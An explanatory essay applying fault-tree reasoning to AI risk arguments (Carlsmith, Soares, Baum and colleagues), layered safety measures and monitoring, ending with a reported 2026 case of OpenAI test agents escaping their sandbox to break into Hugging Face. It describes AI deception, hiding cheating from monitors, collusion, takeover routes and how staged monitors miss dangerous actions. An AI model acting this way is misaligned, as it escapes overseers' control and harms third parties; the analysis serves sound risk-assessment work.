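All four trees may be wrong. Barrett and Baum say that safe goals may be useless unless they are also stable, and that training during takeoff may work only if the AI is open to it. These examples suggest two routes to safety, one through goals that are both safe and stable, and the other through training an AI that is open to it. Goals are then unsafe only if each route has at least one failure, which has probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 (ignoring the catch-all). Asking which sets of measures would be enough is probably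 more useful than choosing one gate for the whole list.

Later fault trees also have unclear gates. Touzet and colleagues illustrate fault trees with an AI disinformation campaign that destabilizes an election. In their tree, this happens if AI generates convincing fakes AND human oversight misses them OR AI targets persuadable voters OR recommendation algorithms amplify the content. They give no brackets. By the usual convention, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so amplification alone would destabilize the election, even without any fakes. If the four events are independent and each has probability 0.5, the probability of destabilization on that reading is 0.81. If the campaign instead needs fakes, a failure to detect them, and either targeting or amplification, the probability is 0.19.

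### Bostrom and Goertzel in one tree

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) assigns numbers to ASI-PATH to represent a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It matches three points of disagreement to three of the six conditions.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people could detect an AI's bad values in time to contain it. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel expects a weaker AI to give itself away before it learns to deceive, which Baum and colleagues call the "sordid stumble". Bostrom also thinks it is very hard to give an AI good values, while Goertzel thinks only that it is harder than teaching it most other things. Bostrom expects an AI with bad values to protect whatever goals it has, while Goertzel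 suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, which could be acceptable to humans.

Baum and colleagues estimated the probabilities that follow from each man's position, and then weighted the positions by how convincing they found them.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
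| People fail to make goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | | 0.25 |

They set the other three conditions to one, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of these three. The two positions differ by a factor of about five. Most of the difference comes from the two conditions about goals, which contribute factors of 2.25 and 1.9, while containment contributes only 1.2. The tree is useful here because it shows that settling the argument about the treacherous turn would hardly change the estimate. Giving full weight to Bostrom's view of containment raises it only from 0.25 to 0.30.

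That result depends on the small gap they assumed between 0.6 and 0.5. They gave the treacherous turn little weight partly because the AIs of 2017 were far from able to fool people with a web of lies. The more recent experiment described above, on penalizing signs of cheating, gives each side some support, since the model revealed its intentions at first and hid them only after heavy training.

Baum and colleagues acknowledged that their numbers were weak. They did not survey the two men, and they expected to revise the figures significantly. They set the probability of creating a seed AI at one in their estimate of 0.25, though they thought its creation far from certain. If that probability were 0.1, the estimate would fall to 0.025. They also assumed that one of the two men is right about each question, although both could be wrong.

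With equal weights for Bostrom and Goertzel, Baum and colleagues average the two men's probabilities for each condition and then multiply the averages, which gives 0.26. This assumes that being right about one condition is no evidence of being right about the others. Someone who thinks that either Bostrom or Goertzel is right about all three should instead multiply each man's probabilities and then average the two results, which gives 0.31.

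The AND gate also fits Goertzel's idea badly. If all AIs converged on the same values, an AI with good values would converge on them too, so its designers' success would make no difference. Baum and colleagues mention that such an AI could drift towards bad values, but in their tree, good values at the start are enough to prevent a catastrophe. With their figures, full convergence would make the risk on Goertzel's view 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 instead of 0.1. An AI's tendency to keep its goals is therefore like the power supply in the gas-and-power example. It raises the risk if designers are more likely than convergence to produce bad goals, and lowers it otherwise.

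Baum and colleagues used the tree to examine how strictly to confine an AI. Cutting it off from the outside world makes containment more likely to succeed but may keep it from learning human values. Bostrom favours strict confinement, and Goertzel thinks an open project is safer. The tree multiplies the probability that containment fails by the probability that the AI's goals are unsafe, so confinement reduces the risk if it lowers the first by a larger factor than it raises the second. For example, if confinement cut the probability of containment failure from 0.51 to 0.40, it would help as long as the probability of unsafe goals rose from 0.55 to no more than 0.70. Nobody has measured either effect, but asking which is larger is a much narrower question than asking whether confinement is a good idea.

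### Scenario models of 2025 and 2026

More recent work also covers nearer dangers, such as criminals using AI for cyberattacks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns methods from older industries into a workbook that guides an assessor through the analysis. The assessor traces causal chains forward from features of the AI system and backward from possible harms. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), these features include the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and the results are broad bands of risk, not exact probabilities.

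The likelihood formula, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, report it, is

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

This is the general rule for "and", so it doesn't assume independence, but the assessor has to supply conditional probabilities. The last factor, for instance, is the chance of harm given that someone misuses this particular capability, which could be much higher than the chance of harm from an average attack.

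Murray and colleagues build a separate model for each scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their cybersecurity categories allow 560 combinations, from which they choose a small representative set. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. In an invented example, if 50 groups each make four attempts a year, one attempt in a hundred succeeds and each success causes $5 million in damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected damage rises to $40 million a year.

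They estimate an attack's probability of success by breaking the attack into steps, much as in a fault tree. They first make their own estimates of each step for an attack without AI, using historical rates and incident reports, and ask experts in the field to review the figures. Experts then estimate most of the steps again for an attack with AI, knowing the AI's ability only from the hardest task it can solve on a standard test. A computer simulation combines the estimates, drawing all the values in each run from one expert. This preserves the tendency of some experts to be pessimistic about everything. Averaging each step separately would lose that tendency, as it did for Bostrom and Goertzel.

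The method takes experts up to a month of part-time work per model, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as simulated experts. To check their review process, they showed a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This shows that the expert was paying attention and could spot bad figures, but not that the other nine were accurate.

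Besides AND and OR, they use a "CHOICE" gate for an attacker who must commit to one route. Someone stealing data might send it out through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both could expose the theft. If the routes succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, an OR gate gives 0.72 for independent attempts, while a CHOICE gate gives at most 0.6. (Their printed formula for the AND gate seems to contain a mistake, since it gives a probability of one when none of the required steps has occurred. Their formula for a complete attack path, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps, is correct.)

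### Independence and Bayesian networks

In an account of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues write that most current models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption that is "rarely justified". For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Modellers assume independence partly to save work, since five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have 45.

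Murray and colleagues condition each step on the success of the earlier ones, but they acknowledge leaving out other links. One is that more people will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed. In the invented example above, if the doubled success rate also attracted twice as many groups, the damage would be $80 million a year instead of $40 million.

Both groups see Bayesian networks as a way to represent such links. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events or quantities, with arrows from each one to those it directly influences. It also specifies how likely each event or value is under every combination of its direct influences. An attacker's skill can then appear once, with an arrow to every step of the attack.

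```
                   Attacker's skill
                          |
      +---------+---------+---------+---------+
      |         |         |         |         |
      v         v         v         v         v
   Step 1    Step 2    Step 3    Step 4    Step 5
```

Suppose that an attack has five steps, and that half of attackers are skilled. A skilled attacker succeeds at each step with probability 0.9 and an unskilled one with probability 0.1. Each step succeeds half the time on average, so a tree that treats the steps as independent gives the whole attack a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The network gives the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.1⁵, about 0.30, more than nine times as high.

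A network also lets us use evidence about one step to update the probabilities of the others. If an attacker completes the first step, they are probably skilled, so the probability of completing the other four rises to 0.59. If the steps were independent, it would stay at 0.5⁴, or 0.06. This updating is useful when an AI's test results bear on several steps at once.

An ordinary fault tree can reach the same answers as a Bayesian network if the analyst solves it once for skilled attackers and once for unskilled ones, as with the cross-pipe in the bridge network. Murray and colleagues combine the two methods by putting fragments of fault trees inside a Bayesian network. The Bayesian network's advantage grows with the number of shared causes, because each one can double the number of cases that an analyst would otherwise have to solve separately.

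Networks also have drawbacks. An event with ten yes-or-no influences may need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and experts already struggle to estimate a few. A standard network also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. Workshop participants doubted that extra detail is worth having when the data are so poor.

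Many of them favoured building several different models and comparing the results. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is useful when two models agree on which safety measure would reduce a risk most, even if they disagree about its size. They are right if the models make different assumptions. Models that all treat the steps of an attack as independent can agree closely and all underestimate the risk by a factor of nine, as in the example above. They would also all overrate a measure that blocks only one step, because they leave out the fact that an attacker who gets past the first four steps is probably skilled enough for the fifth.

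## Premise-by-premise AI risk arguments read as fault trees

Some arguments about AI catastrophe are lists of premises with a probability for each. One of the most influential comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. It concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). An APS system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and its model of the world shows what it would gain from power over people. His premises are that, by 2070,

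1. it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems,
2. there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them,
3. it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy,
4. some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage,
5. this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and
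6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future.

The argument needs all six, so they go under one AND gate.

```
          Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070
                                    |
                                 [ AND ]
                                    |
      +-----------+-----------+-----+-----+-----------+-----------+
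      |           |           |           |           |           |
 APS systems   Strong     Alignment    Harmful    Humanity    That is a
   become    incentives   is harder    power-       loses    catastrophe
  feasible                             seeking      power
    0.65        0.80        0.40        0.65        0.40        0.95
```

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises, and their product is 0.051, or about 5 percent. Carlsmith made these estimates in April 2021, called them "highly-unstable", and found that the total ranged from about 1 percent with low inputs to about 40 percent with high ones. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent without giving new figures for the premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the future of the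 human species. That figure has no end date and isn't tied to the six premises, so it doesn't directly update the original 5 percent.

### Conditions, failures and hidden gates

Premises 1 and 2 are background conditions, which can come true without anybody making a mistake. Given both, the remaining four have a combined probability of 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.10. For a reader who now considers the first two certain, Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply a probability of about 10 percent, not 5. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches his premises to a slightly different set of claims, adds the precondition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

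Premise 6 is a judgement about value. Someone who is sure that permanently losing power would be a catastrophe can drop the premise, which raises the total only from 5.1 to 5.4 percent.

That leaves three failures, and none of them is a basic event. Premise 3, for example, requires a misaligned system to look attractive, which could happen in several ways. The system might hide its aims, its developers might overrate their control over a very useful product, or competition might push them to deploy a system they know is risky. Any one of these is enough, so they belong under an OR gate.

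Premise 4 has a hidden OR gate too, because any of many developers could cause the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of deploying a system that causes it. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, almost exactly Carlsmith's 65 percent. His estimate is therefore compatible with thinking that the typical developer is unlikely to cause the damage. Premise 4 also has an AND gate, because he expects smaller incidents first, and people must have responded badly to those for the premise to hold.

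Premise 5 has a similar structure. An AI could gain power through hacking, money, persuasion or weapons, among other means, but the premise also requires that attempts to stop it fail. Carlsmith adds that no single AI has to win, because many competing systems could still leave humans with no power.

One fact could also support several premises. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the usual arguments for premises 3 and 4 both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because it helps with so many goals. In a fully drawn fault tree, instrumental convergence would be a repeated event, like the shut valve that stopped the water from both pumps.

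Thorstad says the argument needs a much stronger claim, that many kinds of AI would pursue power even if this permanently disempowered humanity. Money helps with most human goals, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other things. If he is right, premises 3, 4 and 5 become less likely together. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, when he asked, refused to give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. This is weak evidence, since a model's stated intentions can differ from its behaviour, as in the earlier experiment where a model learned to hide its cheating. But his point about the argument's structure holds even if AIs probably will seek power, because evidence for instrumental convergence should raise several of the probabilities together.

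### One doubt behind six premises

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities does not assume independence, because each is conditional on the earlier premises. (Thorstad restates the premises without the conditions, and multiplying probabilities for that version would assume independence.)

The difficulty is in estimating the conditional probabilities. Suppose that six premises have the same probability, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and that they are independent once this is known. This is the state-of-knowledge correlation again, with premises in place of identical parts. The probability that all six are true is

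(0.1⁶ + 0.9⁶) / 2 = 0.27.

Each of the six premises has an average probability of 0.5, and multiplying these averages gives 0.5⁶ = 0.016, about one-seventeenth of the correct probability. The correct probability is the product of the premises' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Probability, given that the earlier ones are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
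| 2 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.90 each |

The second figure rises to 0.82 for the same reason it did with two identical parts. Someone who leaves the later premises near 0.5 has labelled each number "given the earlier premises" without adjusting it for them. Carlsmith himself warns that it may be hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have turned out true.

His own figures do not rise in this way, but that doesn't show that he made the mistake. Some of his premises are stronger claims than others, and some may make later ones less likely. For example, if misaligned systems are common, there may be more early incidents, which could prompt people to act before the damage reaches $1 trillion.

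### Routes that skip a premise

Even perfect conditional probabilities give the probability of only one route to catastrophe, so Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound. It leaves out the possibility that someone deploys a misaligned system by accident, although nobody found it attractive to deploy, or builds APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. It also leaves out power-seeking by systems that don't meet his definition of APS. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases.

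These routes share most of their events with the main one. The curiosity route replaces only premise 2, so "strong incentives" and "somebody builds them anyway" should be inputs to the same OR gate.

Judging by Carlsmith's figures, this particular omission probably matters little. He also gives a three-premise version of the argument, which drops the premise about incentives and lowers the probability of the alignment premise from 0.40 to 0.35. If 0.40 is right for the 80 percent of cases with strong incentives, the probability for the other 20 percent must be 0.15 to give an average of 0.35. If the later premises keep the same probabilities, cases without strong incentives add at most 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about half a percentage point, to the overall probability.

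The three-premise version gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.046. This should be no lower than the 0.051 from the six-premise version, because any case that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three. The discrepancy is small compared with his uncertainty, and he rounds both to 5 percent.

He deliberately excluded from his top event catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people power and those in which misaligned AI does harm without seeking power. These routes would join his whole argument under a higher OR gate, so 5 percent was not his estimate of the total risk from AI.

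### Soares's conditions for survival

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), starts from what humanity needs in order to survive and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90 percent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level abilities across most fields. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI.

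His list has about fifteen conditions in three groups. The world must be in a state where somebody can use AGI to prevent disaster, which includes having enough time and no disastrous interference from governments. Researchers must solve alignment well enough. The organizations that first build AGI must handle it well, for example by recognizing false solutions and preventing leaks. If survival requires all of these conditions, then by De Morgan's rule the failure of any one is enough for ruin.

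```
                     Ruin from misaligned AI
                                |
                              [ OR ]
                                |
            +-------------------+-------------------+
            |                   |                   |
        World not           Alignment         Organizations
          ready            not solved         mishandle AGI
            |                   |                   |
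          [ OR ]              [ OR ]              [ OR ]
            |                   |                   |
        any of 4            any of 5            any of 6
        failures            failures            failures
```

Drawn this way, the tree has fifteen single points of failure. Even if each condition had an independent 90 percent chance of being met, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent.

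Soares says that the conditions "aren't totally disjunctive", because a good enough technical solution might make up for poor teamwork or poor global coordination. Some conditions also contain an "or". For example, researchers must do much of the alignment work before they have an AGI to study, or the world must hold off deploying misaligned AGI until they finish. Ruin by this route requires both to fail, so the two failures form a cut set of order two.

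Several of the other conditions share events. Leaks, splits within a team and races between companies are listed separately, but each does harm largely by reducing the time available for alignment. Similarly, researchers need much the same understanding to foresee lethal problems, tell real solutions from fake ones and recognize warning signs. The lack of any workable strategy for using early AGI to prevent disaster is the best candidate for a separate cut set, since good teams could not make up for it.

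Every route also requires a rogue AI to defeat humanity, an event missing from the list. A commenter called titotal objected that Soares's post takes this for granted. Adding this condition puts an AND gate at the top of the tree, so none of the fifteen failures is enough alone. If the condition has a probability of one half whichever failure occurs, the risk of ruin is at most one half.

Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that humans are poor at science compared with what is possible. He pointed out that the last human win against the best Go AI came only about a year after an AI first beat a professional player. He called this a strong hint, not a proof, which seems fair because Go has fixed rules and an AI can practise it millions of times, whereas it couldn't rehearse a takeover in the same way. Even if Bensinger is right, the condition belongs in the tree, with a probability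 close to one.

Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated and attributes this to humanity's general competence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 10 percent chance of proving competent about AI. If it does, it meets each of the fifteen conditions with probability 0.98, and otherwise with probability 0.5. Its chance of survival is then about 0.1 × 0.98¹⁵, or 0.074, because the other case adds almost nothing. Multiplying the average probabilities of the fifteen conditions would give about 0.0001.

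In this example, five more conditions of the same kind would lower the chance of survival only from 7.4 to 6.7 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the 10 percent. Soares similarly argues that no number of extra problems can push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

His main evidence for low competence is the response to COVID-19, including early US restrictions on private testing. Carlsmith suggests the reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, both much smaller disasters, as a comparison. A few cases from other fields are a weak basis for high confidence either way.

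### The same gate with different numbers

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares warns of a "multi-stage fallacy", in which people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each premise a probability of about one half. Multiplying the probabilities then gives about 1.6 percent for six premises and 12.5 percent for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent lies between the two.

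Carlsmith had also restated his premises as reasons to expect survival, but Soares points out that this doesn't help. Any one of those reasons would be enough for survival, so the same habit of giving each of the six a probability near one half would push the chance of survival towards 63 in 64.

Soares's own estimates show a milder version of the effect. He gets 77 percent from the three-premise version and 69 percent from the six-premise version. Carlsmith gets about 5 percent from both, but he tried to make his numbers consistent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises did not influence him.

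| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Strong incentives | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Alignment is harder | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Harmful power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Humanity loses power | 0.40 | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| That is a catastrophe | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All six | 0.05 | 0.69 | 13 |

Soares gets 69 percent from the same AND gate that Carlsmith uses to get 5 percent, so an argument with many premises does not have to produce a low probability. Their different estimates for two premises, on how difficult alignment is and on whether serious damage grows into a complete loss of human power, together account for a factor of more than five in the gap.

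On the second of these, Soares argues that there is only a narrow range of capability in which an AI could do $1 trillion of damage but could not disempower everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and considered raising his probability for premise 5 to reflect a closer link with premise 4. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.60 would increase his total from 5.1 to 7.7 percent.

Soares also wants the case for survival written with an AND gate. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. He gives these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which makes the chance of survival 22.5 percent. Carlsmith replied that survival surely does not require all three, since a less competent community might still solve an easy problem. If any two are enough and the three are independent, the chance of survival rises to 67.5 percent.

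Carlsmith's general answer was that some arguments really do require more things than others. Winning the lottery and, shortly afterwards, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you takes three separate events, however one words it. If an underlying cause connects the premises, he would make that cause a separate premise. He also doubted that routes outside his six premises made up anywhere near half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they made up half, his estimate would rise from 5 percent to about 10, still far below Soares's figure.

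Soares agrees that some arguments need several things at once and others don't, so the choice of gates is a factual question about how events combine. His warning about how people pick their numbers still stands, and it applies equally to long lists of things that must go right.

### Checking an argument of this kind

Readers should identify the top event before looking at any probabilities. Carlsmith's 5 percent is for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, while Soares's figure of over 90 percent is for ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes. Both exclude deliberate misuse. Because the events differ, comparing the two figures directly overstates the disagreement, though the table shows that most of it is real.

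A reader can test the gates by changing one event at a time. If catastrophe could still happen with one premise false and the rest true, the tree is missing an OR gate. If an argument lists many separate dangers and people could still recover when only one of them occurs, that danger needs an AND gate joining it to another event.

A reader can find repeated events by asking what single discovery would change several of the probabilities at once. For Carlsmith's premises, it might be that AIs with very different goals do not seek much power. For Soares's conditions, it might be a competent response to an early AI accident. The reader can then calculate the probability of the argument's conclusion separately with and without that fact, as with the cross-pipe in the bridge network.

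Omitted routes are the hardest thing to notice in a finished argument, as the experiment with the car that would not start showed. A reader who lists a few routes to the same top event before reading the premises can then check which of them the argument covers.

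## Layers of AI safety measures as redundant barriers

Carlsmith and Soares both had to judge whether people would manage to stop a dangerous AI. AI developers hope to do so through defence in depth, the use of several safety measures so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 statement, lists four layers: alignment, sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. If one fails, OpenAI writes, "others help prevent harm". Dung and Mai note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that Google DeepMind also appeals to defence in depth, as a protection against misuse.

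In September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document the safety of a training run before continuing it. The documents would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Ideally, developers would write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that the same rigour will be hard to achieve for AI.

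```
          An AI in training causes serious harm
                            |
                         [ AND ]
                            |
        +-------------------+-------------------+
        |                   |                   |
    Alignment          Containment         Monitoring
    training              fails           does not stop
      fails                                it in time
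```

The AND gate is correct if any one of the three measures would be enough to prevent the harm. A model with good aims does not attempt it, a contained model cannot reach anything important, and with good monitoring, someone stops the model in time.

The proposal is also meant to keep one barrier from weakening another. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the automated graders that reward a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning. In the earlier experiment on cheating, a model penalized for its reasoning learned to hide its intentions. Such training could disable the monitoring without improving the model.

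### From one in ten billion to one in ten

Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together one time in ten, which is ten times as often as the single technique.

The beta-factor model covers the range in between, with β as the shared fraction of each technique's failures:

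P(all ten fail) ≈ β × 0.1 + ((1 − β) × 0.1)¹⁰.

| β | Three techniques | Ten techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0000000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If a tenth of each technique's failures are shared by all ten (β = 0.1), the ten techniques together are no better than the single good one, and seven of them add almost nothing. Even if only one in a billion of each technique's failures were shared, all ten would fail together twice as often as if they were independent, and no realistic number of tests could rule out so small a fraction.

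Nobody has measured β for alignment techniques, but the earlier finding that models from different companies make the same mistakes is a reason to doubt that β is close to zero.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that has a higher failure rate but fails for different reasons. Suppose the existing protections fail 10 percent of the time. Technique A also fails 10 percent of the time, but it fails in 80 percent of the cases where the existing protections have failed. Technique B fails 30 percent of the time, whether or not the existing protections fail. Adding A lowers the overall failure probability from 10 to 8 percent, while adding B lowers it to 3 percent.

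### Seven techniques and what threatens them

To find out which techniques might fail together, Dung and Mai examine seven. One is RLHF, described earlier. The others are:

- AI feedback, in which another model judges the answers by a set of written rules;
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that it will outperform its teacher;
- debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge;
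- iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs and a new AI learns from the combined result;
- representation engineering, in which researchers find and change patterns of internal activity linked to traits such as dishonesty; and
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

They then ask which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. Developers may be unwilling to make the sacrifices that safety requires. AI abilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may start pretending to be aligned early in training. Models may collude with each other. Training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may make it misbehave generally, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Checking a task may be about as hard as doing it. Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

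In the table, X marks a condition that threatens a technique and a question mark an unclear case.

| Technique | Cost | Ability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | X | X | – | X | X | X |
| AI feedback | – | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Weak-to-strong | – | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Debate | ? | X | – | X | X | X | X |
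| Representation engineering | – | – | X | – | – | – | X |
| Iterated amplification | X | – | – | – | – | – | X |
| Scientist AI | X | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |

A reader can search this table for something like minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of conditions that threaten every technique in use. The first three techniques are the cheapest and fit best with how companies train models now. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three, so combining them adds much less protection than one would expect from three techniques.

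Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. The only condition that clearly threatens both is poor generalization from training. At one point they write that, of the two techniques' problems, only early deception affects representation engineering, but their own table and their discussion of the technique contradict this. The mistake matters because a reader who accepts it would miss the one condition that could make both techniques fail.

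No single condition threatens all seven techniques. If unclear cases count as safe, the only pair of conditions that together threaten all seven is high cost and poor carry-over. Four groups of three conditions also threaten all seven, and each combines high cost, early deception and one of the four conditions that threaten debate but not representation engineering. High cost is in the pair and in all four groups because it is the only clear threat to Scientist AI.

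This result is fragile, however. In their text, Dung and Mai say that jumps in ability do threaten Scientist AI, and that deception may threaten iterated amplification. With those two changes, a jump in ability combined with either early deception or poor carry-over threatens all seven techniques. Every technique could then fail even if developers were willing to sacrifice anything else for safety. Dung and Mai give reasons for their judgements in the text, so it is probably more reliable.

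Dung and Mai stress that all the overlaps are judgements, and nobody has tested them. An X means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, whereas the events in a real cut set are together enough to cause the accident. The table contains no probabilities, so it cannot show whether the dangerous pair is common or very rare.

A developer also could not simply use all seven techniques together. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas current models acquire most of their abilities before alignment training. Scientist AI would need a new kind of training. Some of the techniques are therefore alternatives to one another, and those that nobody has adopted do not serve as barriers, although Dung and Mai argue that some are worth keeping in reserve.

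All seven techniques belong to the alignment layer. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from a misaligned model. Those measures might still work even if the failures of the seven techniques were perfectly correlated.

### Steps inside a barrier

A barrier often consists of several steps, all of which must succeed. Monitoring works only if the monitor is running, it recognizes the danger, the alert reaches someone who understands it, and that person stops the model in time. The failures of these steps therefore go under an OR gate. If each of the four steps fails independently one time in ten, monitoring fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

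Suppose a company has three independent barriers with four such steps each. The probability that all three barriers fail is 0.34³, or about 4 percent. Counting the steps as twelve redundant layers would wrongly give 0.1¹², or one in a trillion.

The word "layer" makes this mistake easy. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four layers in OpenAI's expanded monitoring. In the first, quick checks on a model's internal activity pick out suspicious cases. An AI reviewer examines those, and an investigating agent looks more closely at the ones the reviewer flags. People are normally alerted to a dangerous action only if all three stages flag it. If each stage flags 90 percent of the dangerous actions that reach it, the three together catch only 73 percent.

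The later stages reduce false alarms, much as a shutdown system that requires both its channels to agree avoids spurious trips. They can also cause dangers to be missed. To limit this, OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that passed the first check, and skips that check for frontier reinforcement learning and for its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool.

The September proposal includes some redundancy among human reviewers. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto over a training run. An unsafe run would go ahead only if none of them objected. However, they would all read the same safety case, and a persuasive error in it could mislead them all. OpenAI would therefore have another staff member look for such errors and write a dissenting report.

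Training would also pause automatically if nobody answered a high-priority alert in time. This removes one way monitoring can fail, but it doesn't add a barrier.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could get software through a shared internal service. They used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, supports a fault tree with four conditions, each of which seems to have been necessary.

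```
         Test agents break into Hugging Face
                          |
                       [ AND ]
                          |
     +-------------+------+------+-------------+
     |             |             |             |
  Agents go   Containment     Nobody     Hugging Face's
  outside        fails      stops them      defences
  the task                   in time          fail
```

If the agents had stuck to the task, they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. If the sandbox had held, they could not have reached it. Stopping the tests before 11 July would have prevented the breach. Stronger defences at Hugging Face would also have prevented it, since the agents exploited exposed login credentials and flaws in the company's systems.

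OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. These factors made the agents more likely to go outside the task, but not all of them were strictly necessary. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, but the other 7 percent of the tasks discussed were ones that some model had solved.

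The same goes for the safeguards that OpenAI had left off to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the instructions and software in its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. But as with the intruder who makes a thousand attempts, a small chance of an attack in each run can still add up to a large risk over many runs.

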